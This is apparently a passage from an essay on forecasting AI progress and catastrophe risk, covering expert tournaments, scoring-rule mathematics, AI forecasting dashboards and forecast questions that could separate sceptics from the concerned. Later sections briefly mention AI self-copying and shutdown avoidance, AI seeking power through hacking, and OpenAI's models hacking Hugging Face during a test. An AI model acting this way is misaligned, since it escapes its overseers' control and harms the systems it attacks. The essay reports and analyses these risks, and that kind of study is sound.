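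Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize in about 2054. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of this happening that year. That September, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these problems.

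Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, described superintelligence arriving within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this figure to 75%. The scenario's error was still smaller than that of most people who had expected much slower progress.

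### From capability to harm

An estimate of harm from advanced AI combines the chance that people build it with the chance that it causes catastrophe if they do. The failed forecasts concern only the first chance. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and then estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times before the assumption.

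LEAP's experts likewise gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is slow, 5% if it is rapid, and 2% without either assumption. An expert who became certain of rapid progress would therefore multiply their estimate by two and a half, which is far too little to take the sceptics from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%.

The sceptics' errors about AI progress could still be a reason to doubt the second part of their estimate, because they assumed that the world usually changes slowly both when they predicted how fast AI would improve and when they judged whether it could cause rapid extinction. That assumption led to poor predictions of AI progress. But as Todd notes, most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now. AI systems gained abilities early, but the economic disruption that some people expected has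 not followed.

The two errors could partly cancel out. For example, a forecaster might estimate a 10% chance that a powerful system will exist by 2030 and a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 0.1%. The system arrives, but experience with similar systems lowers the estimated chance that it causes a catastrophe to 0.2%. The total risk is now 0.2%, only double the original estimate, even though the forecaster underestimated the chance of the technology by a factor of ten.

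### How many questions it takes to catch an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate rare risks without anyone being able to detect it. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and F and G forecast different events. How many forecasts would each have to make before F had a 95% chance of scoring better?

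Suppose they use the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Let *ε* be G's minimum, 0.01. If an event's true probability *p* is below *ε*, F's expected advantage is

*p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*)).

This is about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025 per question, when averaged over all events, including the 99% for which F and G would give the same number. Luck has a far greater effect, since the score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over *N* questions reduces the effect of luck only in proportion to the square root of *N*, so the number of questions needed grows as 1/*ε*⁴. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constants and get about a hundred million, but including them gives about two billion. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, their figure is on the order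 of a trillion.

These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical whenever *p* is at least 1%, and luck on those questions cancels out. On the rest, F gains about *ε* − *p* if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(*ε*/*p*) if it does. F's average advantage per question is still *ε*²/4, but the variance of the difference between their scores is now also about *ε*²/4, instead of 0.5. For F to have a 95% chance of winning, the average advantage must be 1.645 times its standard error:

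*ε*²/4 = 1.645 × √(*ε*²/(4*N*)).

Solving for *N* gives about 11/*ε*², or roughly 100,000 questions. About 1,100 of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events would happen. Organisers who could identify such events in advance would need only those 1,100 questions.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. By the rule of three, it would be strong evidence against G if none of them happened.

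Small probabilities remain difficult to check. If G's minimum were one in 10,000, F would need about 110,000 shared questions about events rarer than that, and the whole tournament had only 172. Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection also still applies. An excellent record on thousands of rare political or financial events might be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill at predicting AI catastrophe, because the causes are so different.

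They also suspect that the scoring rule encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who assigns 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.002% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%. That can look alarmist to someone who thinks the lower figure is correct, but the average is also the number needed to calculate expected losses.

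### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September, is a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. Each week several leading models search the web and submit probabilities with short explanations, and the dashboard shows the median. On September 10 the median forecast of the four models then in use was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050. The 2050 forecast is three times the LEAP experts' figure. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

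The models also forecast whether the total harm from AI-related incidents, cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics will pass a series of rising thresholds. Each threshold can be reached through deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. For example, one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Human forecasters would tire of answering so many related questions. Within a few years, people should know whether losses have passed the lower thresholds and could use the results to check how well calibrated the models are. If the models do well, their forecasts for larger losses might deserve more trust.

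Losses of different sizes can have different causes, though, so good forecasts of small losses would not be enough. LEAP's experts expect annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. Such fraud could total $220 billion over several years without showing whether people can keep control of a more capable system.

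AI models' record on ordinary forecasting questions justifies some trust. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how much this skill declines on more unusual questions.

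One such type is the conditional question, which asks how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. AIRO uses conditional forecasts to study how risk depends on AI progress. For example, the models' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when the forecasts assumed faster progress over the next six months than the models had predicted.

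Questions about causes are harder still. A forecaster might correctly predict more AI disasters in countries that adopt strict rules, because governments adopt them when they see danger coming. The forecast would not show that the rules caused the disasters. To test whether models can distinguish causation from correlation, researchers at the institute are using the strategy game *Freeciv*. Unlike in the real world, they can return to a saved position, change one thing and play again.

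AI models and people are both weak at forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, though some experts doubt that this shows a special problem. Many forecasts about AI assume the same pace of progress, so if that assumption is wrong, dozens of them can fail together.

It is also unclear how much the models add to what people have already said. They learned from human writing and can find LEAP's results online, so agreement between their forecasts and LEAP's would be weak evidence that either is right. Narayanan and Kapoor raised a similar worry about human forecasters, who may treat the medians from the 2022 tournament as a starting point and adjust them only slightly.

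### Events that would separate the camps

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's estimates of AI risk. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers scored each question by how much the forecasters expected to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing whether extinction would happen.

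The best question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and people would fail to respond effectively. Another, which scored 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms on a large scale by 2030, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions the researchers took from forecasting websites scored only 0.28%.

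Even good questions score low because people's estimates already allow for what they expect to happen. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and would raise it to 1% after an event they think has a 5% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, their estimate should fall to about 0.07%. Either way, the sceptic would still be far from 20%. In the project with the two groups, one of the best questions that people could answer by 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

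The groups also wanted different evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but said they would respond to demonstrations of AI seeking power or to the development of lethal new technologies. The concerned group cared more about whether alignment research was succeeding, and would worry less if years passed without models showing dangerous abilities.

A question's exact wording can decide whether an event counts. In one question, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it seeks power by means such as hacking. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and OpenAI stopped the test, but it is unclear whether this cost enough to count or whether the models were seeking power.

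An event can show which group is right only if the groups also disagree about how likely it is. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, that will strongly favour the experts' view of AI progress. But the forecasts that assumed AGI suggest that most of the disagreement about extinction would remain.

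An AI disaster that killed 50 people might not show which group is right. LEAP's superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an event that deadly or costly by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. In their written reasons, they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would make governments act before one could kill a tenth of humanity, so the response to the first serious disaster may be more useful to watch. If developers and governments quickly fixed its cause, that would support the sceptics, but if more capable models kept failing in the same way, that would support the people who are most worried.
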